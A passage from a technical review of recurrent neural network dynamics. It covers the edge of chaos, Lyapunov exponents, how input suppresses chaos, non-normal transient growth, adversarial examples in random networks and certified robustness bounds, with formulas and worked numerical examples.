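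The other counterexample concerns memory. Near the edge, a reservoir responds more slowly, which is the same as having a longer memory. When Carroll used input from a rapidly changing three-variable map, the slower reservoir could not keep up, so its error increased. The same reservoir did best at the edge when its input came from the Lorenz system. Carroll searched through random parameters to find examples of both kinds, so the results show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026) draw on these results in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* to present the edge-of-chaos rule as not universally valid.

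Several of Carroll's reservoirs also blew up while their long-run exponent was still negative, so that exponent did not predict the failure. The single-step exponent was positive in some parts of their state space, and a reservoir that entered one of those parts could burst to a large amplitude and never recover.

### Order and chaos across layers

A deep network without recurrence has a similar transition before training, with layers in place of time steps. Ben Poole and colleagues analysed it in 2016 in *Exponential Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks through Transient Chaos*. Each layer has its own random weights, with variance g²/N as before. Give the network two slightly different inputs, and the squared distance between them changes at each layer by the same average factor as in the discrete-time recurrent network,

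χ = g² ⟨φ′(h)²⟩,

where φ′(h) is again the slope of the tanh curve. At g = 2, a small difference grows about 22-fold in length over 20 layers.

In *Deep Information Propagation* (2017), Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues asked how deep a signal can travel. When χ is below 1, the squared distance between two inputs falls by a factor of e every

ξ = −1/ln χ

layers. Without biases, g = 0.9 gives a ξ of just under 5 layers, and g = 0.99 gives about 50. Far beyond this depth, all inputs look the same to the readout. In the chaotic phase the signal gets lost in a different way, since any two inputs end up equally dissimilar however alike they were at the start. The depth over which this happens also becomes infinite at the transition.

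Training depends on the same factor, χ. The error's derivatives pass backward through the layers, and their average squared size is multiplied by χ at each one, so they vanish in a deep ordered network and explode in a deep chaotic one. Schoenholz and colleagues found that they could train networks up to roughly 6ξ layers deep.

The factor χ describes a typical small difference, though, not the worst one. A large square matrix of random weights multiplies the length of most vectors by about g, but it multiplies the length of the most amplified vector by 2g. At g = 0.9, with every unit on the steep part of its curve, one layer shrinks a typical difference by 10 percent but increases the worst one by 80 percent.

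### Evaluating a recurrence in parallel

The sharpest recent success for the exponent concerns speed. A recurrent network normally needs T steps, one after another, to process a sequence of length T, which wastes hardware that can do thousands of calculations at once. A newer approach guesses all T states together and then corrects them. It measures the error of the guess by

L = ½ Σ ‖s(t) − f_t(s(t−1))‖²,

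where s(t) is the guessed state at step t and f_t is the update rule with that step's input. L is zero only for the true trajectory. A solver called DEER replaces the recurrence with a linear approximation around the current guess, solves the linear version in parallel, and repeats. Each round takes time proportional to log T, so the method is fast if it needs few rounds.

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, proved that the Lyapunov exponent λ controls how hard this problem is. Their measure of difficulty is the largest constant μ for which half the squared gradient of L is always at least μL. If μ is tiny, L can be almost flat where the guess is still wrong. They assume that any product of k successive Jacobians has a size between b e^(λk) and a e^(λk), where b is at most 1 and a is at least 1. Then

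(1/a) · (e^λ − 1)/(e^(λT) − 1) ≤ √μ ≤ min( (1/b) · e^(−λ(T−1)), 1 ).

For a = b = 1 and a sequence of 1,000 steps, √μ is at least 0.095 when the exponent is −0.1 and at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when it is +0.1. Making the sequence longer barely changes the first bound.

The reason is the usual one for chaos. Suppose that a guess gets the first state slightly wrong but follows the update rule exactly from then on. L is tiny, because only one step contains an error, yet in a chaotic network the later states may be nowhere near the true ones. The same growth limits prediction. If the starting state is off by δ(0) and the largest acceptable error is Δ, a forecast lasts for about

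(1/λ) ln( Δ / ‖δ(0)‖ )

steps. With an exponent of 0.1, a starting error of one millionth and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 115 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only 69.

To test the theorem, Gonzalez and colleagues generated random 100-unit networks with mild periodic input and varied g from 0.5 to 2. For sequences of 1,000 steps, the number of solver rounds rose sharply where the exponent crossed zero, at g of about 1.2 in these networks. On the chaotic side, many runs used all 1,000 rounds allowed. DEER ran about ten times faster than ordinary evaluation for predictable networks, but between ten and a hundred times slower for chaotic ones. In one chaotic network, the solver brought L to zero within numerical precision, but its trajectory still diverged from the true one at around step 300.

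This gives developers a reason unrelated to robustness to keep the exponent negative. In *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), Gonzalez estimates that the solver needs on the order of log T rounds when the dynamics are stable. Gonzalez and colleagues point to a 7-billion-parameter recurrent language model whose developers limited the size of its weight matrices, which made the model contracting and the solver fast.

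These results are about memory, separation, trainability and predictability. None of the experiments searched for the most damaging input change, and an example from Gonzalez and colleagues shows why this matters. They simulated a particle rolling downhill in a landscape with two wells while random inputs jostled it. The exponent was slightly negative, at −0.0145, because the particle spent most of its time inside a well, where disturbances shrink. The solver needed at most about 35 rounds for 10,000 steps. But disturbances grow on the ridge between the wells, where a small push can decide which well the particle falls into.

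## How does input move the boundary between order and chaos?

The 1988 theory describes a network without input, but an agent's recurrent network gets a new observation at every step. Each observation changes the slopes in the Jacobian, which helps determine whether a disturbance grows.

Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2016), in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, added independent random noise to the input of every unit in the 1988 model. With noise that would give an unconnected unit's state a variance of 0.125, chaos began at g = 1.48 instead of g = 1. A network with g = 1.2, which is chaotic without input, is ordered under this noise. Random input also makes the activity of an ordered network irregular, so irregular activity is no longer a sign of chaos.

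### Same input, different starting states

The conditional Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a small difference grows between two copies of a network that receive the same input sequence. The same weights can have a different exponent for a different input sequence, because the sequence changes the Jacobians.

Herbert Jaeger proposed a related condition, the echo state property, in 2001. A network has this property for a given input if all starting states eventually lead to the same trajectory, so that the state depends only on the input history. Some definitions, such as the one in *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025), require this for every bounded input sequence. Manjunath (2020), in *Stability and Memory-loss go Hand-in-Hand*, treats it as a joint property of the network and one particular input, and says most of the literature neglects the input's role. *Dynamics, Complexity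 and Time Series Analysis* (2026) notes that some researchers now use "consistency" for the same idea.

A negative conditional exponent only shows that nearby states converge, whereas the echo state property concerns all starting states. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, illustrate the difference with a single unit:

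h(t+1) = tanh( 1.01 h(t) + w u(t+1) ),

where u is random and lies between −1 and 1. Without input, the unit settles at about 0.17 or −0.17, depending on where it starts. At w = 0.0006, it still has two stable responses to the same input, one near each of these values. Small disturbances of either response shrink by about 2 percent per step, so the exponent is negative, but the unit doesn't have the echo state property. At w = 0.01 there is only one stable response, which switches back and forth between the two old resting places. At w = 0.05 the single response wanders around zero.

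Having two stable responses can help a network remember. Ceni and colleagues trained a 500-unit network to copy one of two input signals to its output, depending on whether the last brief control pulse was "on" or "off". The trained network had two stable responses, apparently one for each setting. If its state had depended only on recent inputs, it would have lost the setting during the long gaps between pulses.

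### How strong input weakens the Jacobian

The main way in which input suppresses chaos is by pushing units toward the flat ends of their curve. Culp and Nicola (2024), in *Input Driven Synchronization of Chaotic Neural Networks*, found a case in which one can calculate the effect exactly. They adjusted random weights so that each unit's incoming weights add up to zero, and fed the same signal to all units. If all units are in the same state, the inputs they send each other cancel, and every unit simply follows the signal. The largest conditional exponent of this synchronised state is

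λ = −1 + μ q,

where μ is the largest real part of any eigenvalue of the weight matrix (about g in a large network) and q is the average slope of the units' curve along the trajectory.

With no input, the units stay at zero, where the slope of tanh is 1, so the formula gives an exponent of g − 1. Input moves the units away from zero and reduces q, the average slope of tanh. For a cosine input with amplitude 1 and a period of 20 time units, q is about 0.69, which gives an exponent of about −0.10 at g = 1.3 and +0.10 at g = 1.6. In simulations with 1,000 units, this input synchronised the network at g = 1.3 but not at g = 1.6.

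When each unit receives different noise, a second mechanism also delays chaos. Schuecker and colleagues compared the onset of chaos with the point at which the Jacobian's eigenvalues first indicate growth in some direction. Flatter slopes move both to larger g, but chaos starts at a still larger g than this growth. Between the two points, some directions are unstable at every moment, but the noise changes them so quickly that a disturbance can't keep growing along any of them. Anyone who inspected the Jacobian at a single moment would therefore wrongly conclude that the network was chaotic. The network's own contribution to memory of past input was largest in this range.

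This second mechanism occurs only in continuous time. For random networks that update in discrete steps, *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos* (2019) attributes the entire shift in the boundary to the network's state more often entering the region where the dynamics contract.

### Why the frequency of the input matters

Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, drove a chaotic network with sine waves. Every unit's input had the same frequency and amplitude but a random phase, so the inputs did not rise and fall together. The units had a time constant of 10 milliseconds and an asymmetric, tanh-like saturating response curve, and g was 1.5.

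A 4 Hz input of amplitude 0.04 produced an oscillation on top of the chaotic activity. At amplitude 0.2, the chaos disappeared and the whole network repeated the same cycle. Mean-field theory shows that this is a true phase transition, with a critical amplitude that depends on g and the input frequency.

Chaos was easiest to suppress at an intermediate input frequency. An amplitude of 0.2 eliminated it only between about 3 and 7 Hz, while a 20 Hz input needed an amplitude of 0.44. This is partly because the leak weakens fast inputs more, reducing a 20 Hz input by 38 percent but a 5 Hz input by only 5 percent. The leak can't explain why very slow inputs also work less well. The undriven chaotic activity has no preferred frequency in this range either, since its power is greatest at zero frequency and falls steadily as frequency increases. Rajan and colleagues found that the best frequency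 for suppressing chaos is roughly twice the inverse of the time over which the chaotic activity fluctuates. Raising g makes these fluctuations faster and larger, which increases both the best frequency and the amplitude required.

Close to the onset of chaos, input can suppress the chaos even when it is weaker than the feedback from the rest of the network. This suppression can also be hard to notice from outside. The part of the response that follows the input changed smoothly as the network crossed the transition, and only the irregular part vanished.

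### When only some units receive the input

In the experiments so far, every unit received input directly. Takasu and Aoyagi (2024), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, gave input to only a fraction p of the units, in a discrete-time network whose curve closely resembles tanh. As the input becomes infinitely strong, the conditional exponent approaches

λ∞ = ½ ln( g² (1 − p) / √(1 + πK) ),

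where K is the variance of the states of the units without input. The driven units saturate completely and stop passing on small disturbances, which accounts for the factor 1 − p. They still send large signals to the other units, and these signals determine K. If too few units are driven, disturbances keep growing among the rest.

At g = 1.5, the critical fraction is about 7.4 percent. In simulations, networks with 5 or 7 percent of their units driven stayed chaotic at every input strength tested, while those with 15 or 50 percent driven became ordered when the input was strong enough. More strongly coupled networks need input to a much larger fraction of their units to become ordered. At g = 3, the formula gives a critical fraction of about 44 percent. With 60 percent of units driven, the exponent fell below zero when the input's standard deviation was around 20, but with 40 percent it stayed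 positive at every strength tested.

The critical fraction depends only on how chaotic the network is without input. Removing connections lowers this fraction only to the extent that it weakens the chaos.

Takasu and Aoyagi derived the limit for ordinary input signals of increasing strength. They note that precisely constructed signals, like those engineers use to control chaotic systems, could still stabilise a network below the critical fraction. Ceni and colleagues proved that if every unit receives input, large enough inputs force a single stable response, except for inputs that nearly cancel out at some unit.

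### When every unit receives the same input

A uniform input can suppress chaos in the standard model. When Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky applied the same constant input to all 1,000 units of a chaotic network, the irregular fluctuations stopped completely (*Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2009).

Input suppresses chaos much less effectively in balanced networks, a model of brain circuits in which strong inhibition cancels strong excitation. In *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks*, Engelken, Ingrosso and colleagues (2022) gave random weights a negative average, so that a rise in overall activity caused more inhibition. They then added a sine wave to a constant input of size √N I₀. In one condition, all units received the wave in the same phase (common input). In the other, each unit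 received it with its own random phase (independent input).

When input shared by all units rises, they become more active and inhibit each other, which cancels most of the rise. The amplitude needed to suppress chaos therefore grows in proportion to √N, where N is the number of units, so a network four times as large needs twice the amplitude. When each unit receives independent input, the average across units hardly changes, so there is little to cancel and the required amplitude levels off as N grows.

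Common input needs a larger amplitude than independent input to suppress chaos, and the difference is largest for slow input near the onset of chaos, which is at g = √2 in this model. There, an arbitrarily small independent input suppresses chaos, but common input needs an amplitude of √N I₀, or about 71 for 5,000 units and I₀ = 1. At g = 1.5, the paper's approximation for independent input gives an amplitude of about 1.2.

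Slow input common to all units suppresses chaos only by silencing the network. When its amplitude exceeds √N I₀, the total input is negative for part of each cycle. All units then fall silent, and disturbances shrink at the rate of the leak. The Lyapunov exponent becomes negative if disturbances shrink more in these silent periods than they grow in the chaotic ones. A sine wave can silence the network for at most half of the time, so no amplitude can suppress chaos if disturbances grow faster in the active periods than they shrink in the silent ones.

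For faster input, common input suppresses chaos at a smaller amplitude than independent input when the coupling strength g is large. Near the onset of chaos, both kinds need only small amplitudes.

### One set of weights, several regimes

With fixed weights and an input amplitude of 0.2, the network of Rajan and colleagues is ordered when the input frequency is 5 Hz and chaotic when it is 20 Hz, so the weights alone do not determine its Lyapunov exponent. The pattern of repeats in an input can also matter. *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (2023) describes a network whose number of stable responses changes with how long each input symbol repeats.

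An exponent measured on one set of inputs may therefore not hold in use. Reservoir computers that make forecasts are an extreme case, because they receive real data during training but their own predictions afterwards. Jalan and colleagues show that the trained system is then an undriven network with recurrent matrix A + W_in W_out, where A is the original recurrent matrix and W_in and W_out are the input and output weights.

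Whoever chooses the input can presumably also choose the regime, for example by speeding up a signal that had been suppressing chaos, although this is an inference. Ceni and colleagues call changes in the number of responses a "potential source of computational errors", and Manjunath warns that some input patterns could drive a system into an unstable regime, but neither study had an attacker search for such inputs. It is also unclear how often a small change would be enough. Going from 5 to 20 Hz replaces the entire signal, while an adversarial perturbation normally leaves most of it intact. Small changes seem most likely to switch the regime of a network that is close to the boundary.

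### When the inputs differ

An attacker doesn't need to change the regime, however. Like a negative exponent, the echo state property puts no limit on how strongly a network responds to a changed input. Consider a unit with no memory:

h(t+1) = tanh( 100 u(t) ).

Any two copies given the same input reach the same state after one step, wherever they started, which is the fastest possible convergence. Yet changing the input from −0.01 to 0.01 moves the state from −0.76 to 0.76.

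Manjunath proved that, under mild conditions, a network has the echo state property for an input exactly when its response is continuous at that input. This means we can keep the change in the response as small as we like by making the change in the input small enough, but continuity doesn't determine how small the input change must be. For example, the memoryless unit stays within 0.01 of zero only if its input stays within 0.0001 of zero.

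Continuity also depends on how one measures the distance between two input sequences. The usual measure discounts inputs from long ago, so two sequences can count as close even if they once differed greatly. Ceni and colleagues argue that limiting the change at every step is more suitable for studying noise. Limits on how much an attacker can change the input often take that form too.

If a network has more than one stable response, even a tiny change in input can have a permanent effect. Suppose the one-unit network of Ceni and colleagues is resting at 0.17 with no input, then receives an input of −0.001 (after weighting) at every step. The upper resting state no longer exists under this input, and the unit's state becomes negative within 350 steps. When the input stops, the unit settles at −0.17 and stays there. Its Lyapunov exponent is about −0.02 at both resting states.

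## Does the sign of the Lyapunov exponent decide whether a small input change can flip an output?

The one-unit network of Ceni and colleagues changed its output permanently even though its Lyapunov exponent was negative, but a weak input had to push it for hundreds of steps. Other stable networks react far more strongly, and within a few steps. In some chaotic networks, a small disturbance never affects the decision.

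### A stable network that amplifies a disturbance 39-fold

Take a network of two linear units, in which the second feeds strongly into the first:

h₁(t+1) = 0.9 h₁(t) + 10 h₂(t) + u₁(t)

h₂(t+1) = 0.9 h₂(t) + u₂(t).

Its Jacobian at every step is the matrix with 0.9 on the diagonal and 10 above it. The only eigenvalue is 0.9, so the exponent is ln 0.9, or about −0.105, exactly as for a single unit with a = 0.9. But t steps after a disturbance δ of the second unit, the first unit has moved by

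10 t · 0.9^(t−1) · δ.

The factor t is there because the second unit keeps feeding the first, and the power of 0.9 because both units forget. With δ = 0.01, the disturbance develops like this:

| Step | Shift of second unit | Shift of first unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0090 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.0059 | 0.328 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 0.387 |
| 10 | 0.0035 | 0.387 |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 0.270 |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.066 |
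| 63 | 0.00001 | 0.009 |

The disturbance peaks at about 39 times its original size after nine or ten steps and doesn't fall below its original size until step 63. If the sign of h₁ determines the decision and the decision margin is 0.25, this disturbance can reverse the decision at any step from 4 to 21. An attacker who can add 0.01 to u₂ at every step can eventually move h₁ by 10. That is a gain of 1,000, compared with 10 for the single unit with the same exponent.

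Replacing the 10 in the matrix with 10,000 would make this gain a thousand times larger but leave the exponent at ln 0.9. Clark notes that Lyapunov exponents stay the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, and rescaling the second unit is such a change. Limits on an adversarial perturbation depend on the scale because they bound the size of particular input changes. The exponent therefore lacks information that any measure of adversarial robustness needs.

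### Why shrinking directions can add up to growth

Mathematicians call this non-normal transient growth. A normal matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and it can lengthen a disturbance only if it has an eigenvalue with magnitude greater than 1. A non-normal matrix can lengthen a disturbance even without such an eigenvalue.

The reason is easier to see if we change the second unit's 0.9 to 0.8. The matrix then has two eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (−100, 1), which point in almost exactly opposite directions. A disturbance of the second unit is the sum of two long vectors that nearly cancel:

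(0, 1) = 100 · (1, 0) + (−100, 1).

The first vector shrinks by 10 percent per step and the second by 20 percent. After six steps, their lengths have fallen from about 100 to about 53 and 26. The vectors now cancel much less, so the disturbance, which is their sum, has grown 27-fold to a length of about 27.

*Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) gives a general limit on such growth for any matrix with a full set of eigenvectors. After t steps, a disturbance has grown by at most a factor of κρ^t, where ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue and κ measures how close the eigenvectors are to being parallel. With κ = 1,000 and ρ = 0.99, this limit stays above 1 for about 700 steps, so a disturbance could still be larger than it started after hundreds of steps, even though every eigenvalue is below 1 in size. Actual growth can be much smaller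 than the limit. For the matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, κ is about 200.

*Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) shows that, in leaky linear networks in continuous time, some disturbance grows at first if and only if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix's symmetric part exceeds 1. Such growth occurs, for example, around the silent state of the standard random network at g = 0.9.

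Trained networks generally seem to be non-normal. In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020), every trained network was at least somewhat non-normal, even those that started with normal weight matrices, and disturbances grew temporarily. Some designers want non-normality because it helps a network learn long-range dependencies. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) describes a network that is non-normal by design but keeps all eigenvalues at size 1, so disturbances grow polynomially in time instead of exponentially. With ones on the diagonal, for instance, the two-unit network would amplify a disturbance tenfold after one step and a hundredfold after ten.

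Disturbances grow this way only in some directions. In the two-unit network, a disturbance of the first unit fades. *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) finds that the average trajectory is not amplified, and cites a figure of 9 percent for the share of eigendirections that are amplified. Random noise would mostly miss these directions, so a network could pass a test with noise and still fail against an attacker who computes them.

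### Chaos that never reaches the decision

Now suppose that a network is chaotic, with an exponent of 0.1 per step. A disturbance of 0.001 reaches a decision margin of 0.1 after

(1/0.1) ln(0.1/0.001) ≈ 46 steps.

If the network gives its answer after 20 steps, the disturbance has grown only to about 0.007 and the decision does not change. This chaotic network takes 23 steps to amplify a disturbance tenfold, which the stable two-unit network can do in one.

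The 46-step figure assumes growth at the average rate. The actual rate varies with the starting point, and *Stability in Chaos* (2017) finds that trajectories of a chaotic system can remain stable "for surprisingly long times". Other trajectories must then separate faster than average.

The readout can also protect the output from a disturbance. If a network has two unconnected parts, one chaotic and one contracting, and the readout uses only the contracting part, then the exponent of the whole network is that of the chaotic part, but disturbances in that part cannot affect the output. Training might produce such a readout, but a random network is unlikely to have one by chance, because its fastest-growing direction involves about a third of the units at any moment, and which units are involved changes over time.

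The difference between two copies of a chaotic network also stops growing once they are as far apart as two typical states. Suppose the output fluctuates chaotically between 0.8 and 1.2, and the network answers "yes" when the output is positive. A tiny disturbance makes the exact output unpredictable, but the answer is always "yes". An input change could still flip the answer by moving the whole range below zero, but the exponential growth of small differences would not cause that shift.

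### Stable to tiny disturbances, unstable to larger ones

In stable chaos, infinitesimal disturbances die out but finite ones do not, so a negative Lyapunov exponent does not guarantee robustness there either.

A unit that resets, as a spiking neuron does, shows how this begins. Let

h(t+1) = 0.9 h(t) + 0.15,

and subtract 1 whenever the result reaches 1. The slope is 0.9 everywhere except at the jump, so the exponent is ln 0.9 on any trajectory that doesn't land exactly on it. But the states 0.944 and 0.945 go to 0.9996 and 0.0005. A difference of 0.001 has become almost 1 in a single step. A difference of 0.0001 from 0.944 would not have reached the jump and would have shrunk to 0.00009.

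In a single unit, such differences eventually disappear. *Emergence of chaotic behaviour in linearly stable systems* argues that they survive in larger systems because coupling between units lets finite disturbances sustain themselves. According to the review *Stable chaos* (2009), the irregular activity is temporary, but its duration grows exponentially with system size, so a large system may never settle in practice. *Dynamical formation of stable irregular transients in discontinuous map systems* (2009) traces the irregularity to trajectories that repeatedly approach a boundary between two long-run outcomes and then jump to a distant state.

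Most trained networks use smooth functions, which have no jumps. The review reports that stable chaos survives when the jumps are smoothed into steep slopes, although growth rates measured over finite times are then sometimes positive. A trained network with very steep internal switches might behave similarly, but these papers studied only simpler systems.

### Adversarial examples in random networks

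The evidence so far consists of examples chosen to make a point. More general proofs show that a typical random feedforward network has adversarial examples close to almost any input, in both the ordered and chaotic phases.

These proofs treat the sign of the network's single output as its decision. There is no correct answer, so "adversarial" just means that a small change reverses the sign. For an input x with d components, the required change typically has a length of order

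‖x‖/√d.

Ignoring constants, this is about 4 percent of the input's length for a small handwritten digit with 784 pixels, and 0.1 percent for an input with a million values.

The simplest case is a linear function, f(x) = w · x, with random weights of variance 1/d. Let d be 10,000 and let the components of x have a typical size of 1, so that x has a length of about 100. The products w_i x_i have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving an output of about 1. An attacker can change x so that every product shifts in the same direction. Because w has a length of about 1, moving x by one unit along w, or 1 percent of x's length, changes the output by about 1, enough to reverse its sign. A random step of the same length changes the output by only about 0.01.

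Many nonlinear networks behave in nearly the same way. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer. For an input of length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, while the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes, has size only about 1/√d. The network is therefore almost linear over distances much larger than 1, and a step of length about 1 along the gradient reverses the output's sign. For ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, they add that a single direction works for different inputs.

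No chaos is involved. A network with one hidden layer does not even have a long run over which to define an exponent.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first of these proofs, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended it to any fixed number of layers whose widths are not too different. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limits on width and allowed many other activation functions. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the direction in which the attack moves.

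In the ReLU case, the coupling strength g doesn't affect which input changes flip the output. The networks have no biases, so multiplying all their weights by the same positive number rescales the output without changing its sign. In a wide random layer about half the units are active, so the average growth factor for squared distances is χ = g²/2 and the order–chaos transition is at g = √2. If a network with g = 1 has all its weights doubled, small differences shrink by 29 percent per layer in the original network and grow by 41 percent in the doubled one. Both networks still make the same decision on every input, so they have the same adversarial examples.

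This also explains how a network can look more robust without being so. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) derived upper limits on how much random input changes alter the output, on average, in ReLU networks whose weights barely move during training. The limit shrinks exponentially with depth when the initial weights correspond to g = 1, but not when they correspond to g = √2. However, before training, the g = 1 network also has smaller outputs, so its decision margins shrink by the same factor as the output changes.

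Depth matters more than g here. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function if its depth grows as a power of the input dimension. Such a network has no adversarial examples because it gives nearly every input the same output. They leave open how sensitivity declines between these two extremes.

### From random feedforward to recurrent networks

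None of these proofs covers recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step. Extending them to recurrent networks is an inference, best supported by Daniely (2025), *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*.

Daniely's argument works even when the network isn't nearly linear. It assumes that reversing the sign of the input always reverses the sign of the output, as in tanh networks without biases. Then half of all rotated versions of an input give a positive output and half give a negative one. These rotated versions form a sphere, and in high dimensions almost every point on a sphere is close to any set that covers half of it. So almost every input has a near neighbour whose output has the opposite sign. This proves that adversarial examples exist but doesn't show how to find them.

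For a fully connected first layer and 10,000 inputs, the theorem guarantees, with a probability of at least 91 percent, an adversarial example whose distance from the input is at most 10 percent of the input's length. The first layer must be random and independent of the later layers, which can have any weights and any depth.

The argument requires only that negating the input negates the output and that rotating the input makes no difference on average over the random first-layer weights. A recurrent tanh network has both properties if it has random Gaussian input weights, independent recurrent and readout weights, no biases and a starting state of zero. The conclusion should therefore hold for such a network at any g. It is useful only if the input at each step has many components, because d is the size of one step's input, not the length of the sequence. The theorem guarantees nothing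 for a controller that reads five sensors, for example.

Another gap is that trained weights are no longer random. Daniely and Schacham trained feedforward networks of two to eight layers to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using images scaled to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 test images, they found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that the initial randomness is the cause. In a simplified setting where training barely changes the weights, Dohmatob and Bietti did find that networks can inherit fragility from their random starting weights (*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, 2022).

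### A condition that guarantees robustness

Contraction, together with a limit on the effect of each input, does rule out flipped decisions. Suppose that every step brings any two states closer by at least a factor ρ, and adds at most b times the input change. If the attacker changes each input by at most ε, the effects add up as they did for the stable one-unit network, and the state moves by at most

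bε/(1 − ρ).

This holds for input sequences of any length and changes of any size, so it does not rely on the exponent's assumptions that disturbances are infinitesimal and trajectories are typical. If the readout amplifies a change in the state by at most c, no attack of this kind can flip a decision whose margin is larger than cbε/(1 − ρ).

The same ρ limits memory, because the effect of an input fades by at least this factor at every later step. With b = 1 and ε = 0.01:

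| ρ | Largest possible shift of the state | Steps until at most 1% of an input's effect remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 459 |

Ten times as much memory allows ten times as large a shift. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) proves that a feedforward network given only a limited number of recent inputs can closely approximate any contracting recurrent model. Contracting models are therefore poorly suited to state tracking, which may require remembering a single input indefinitely.

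A contracting network has an exponent of at most ln ρ for every input, but a negative exponent does not imply contraction. The two-unit network from the start of this section has a negative exponent, yet it can increase the distance between two states tenfold in one step. Control engineers often use a looser definition. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) calls a network contracting if differences shrink at least as fast as Kα^t, where α is below 1 and K is an "overshoot". The two-unit network meets that definition, for example with α = 0.95 and a K of about 76. The limit on the state's shift then becomes Kbε/(1 − α), which is 15 for an attack of 0.01 at every step, while the true worst case is about 10. Both are far larger than the attack, so calling a network "contracting" means little for robustness unless K and b are also given.

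### Recurrent networks with certified limits

Brau and colleagues point out that once a developer has a tight limit on a network's gain, certifying a decision takes only one forward pass.

*Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (2022) trained a stable recurrent classifier on handwritten digits. For one class, the theory guaranteed that images the network already classified correctly would keep their label if no input changed by more than 0.0886. When the same constant was added to every input, accuracy stayed at 100 percent even somewhat beyond this limit. The guarantee is conservative because it must cover the worst possible change within the limit, and an added constant is unlikely to be the worst.

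In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) measured how conservative such limits are. They trained 100 small recurrent networks to predict water levels in a simulation of three connected tanks, keeping the norm of the recurrent weight matrix below 1. To bound the gain, they treated every time step as a layer, replaced each tanh with the weaker condition that its slope between any two points lies in a fixed range, and computed the smallest bound that this condition guarantees.

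For a single step, the certified limit was less than 1 percent above the largest gain that a gradient-based search could find. For sequences of up to 100 steps, the gap levelled off at about 30 percent. That is close enough to be useful, although these were small networks on a synthetic task.

Random testing did much worse than the search. Hamelbeck and Schiffer tried 10 million random pairs of inputs, and the largest gain was always below what the search found, with the gap widening for longer sequences. They warn that such tests may "misleadingly suggest low overall model sensitivity". The worst input pairs differed only near the end of the sequence, which makes sense because the effects of early changes in a stable network fade before the output.

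Other researchers build the limit into the network. In *L2RU* (2025), a state-space model, every setting of the trainable parameters satisfies a chosen gain limit, so training cannot violate that limit. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) applies this approach to controllers. If the gains of the controller and the system it controls multiply to less than 1, a standard theorem guarantees that the two are stable together.

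This kind of gain compares the size of the whole output with the size of the whole input. Resistance to adversarial perturbations requires a limit on how much the outputs for two similar inputs can differ, and in a nonlinear network, a limit on this gain doesn't guarantee that. For example, a unit that turns an input u into u sin(100u) never produces an output larger in magnitude than its input, so its gain is at most 1. Yet near u = 1, changing the input by about 0.03 can move the output from about 1 to about −1.

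*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) introduced networks that are all contracting and let the designer set the largest allowed ratio of output differences to input differences. But they are slow because they must solve an equation at every time step. The R2DN design avoids this by connecting a linear system to an ordinary deep network whose outputs are never farther apart than its inputs. In five kinds of task, it ran between 14.5 and 45.7 times faster. It performed similarly on most tasks, slightly worse at modelling aircraft vibrations and classifying small colour images, and better at estimating the state of a simulated chemical process.

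However, Barbara and colleagues ran these tests on networks that were contracting but had no limit on their response to input changes. Training can choose the input weights freely in these networks, so b can be as large as is useful for the task. They left tests of the version that also limits this response for future work.

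## What does training do to the order–chaos transition?

Before training, a recurrent network usually has random weights, so we can calculate its coupling strength g and predict its phase. Training then adds structure to those weights, which can make a silent network active or a chaotic one stable even when it barely changes the typical weight.

### Small changes that depend on the random weights

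Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained 256-unit tanh networks on three tasks from neuroscience. One task was to remember the sign of the last pulse in each of two input channels. Another was to decide whether a noisy signal was positive on average, while ignoring a second signal. The third was to compare two pulses separated by a delay. They then split each trained weight matrix into its initial random part W₀ and the change that training made:

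W = W₀ + ΔW.

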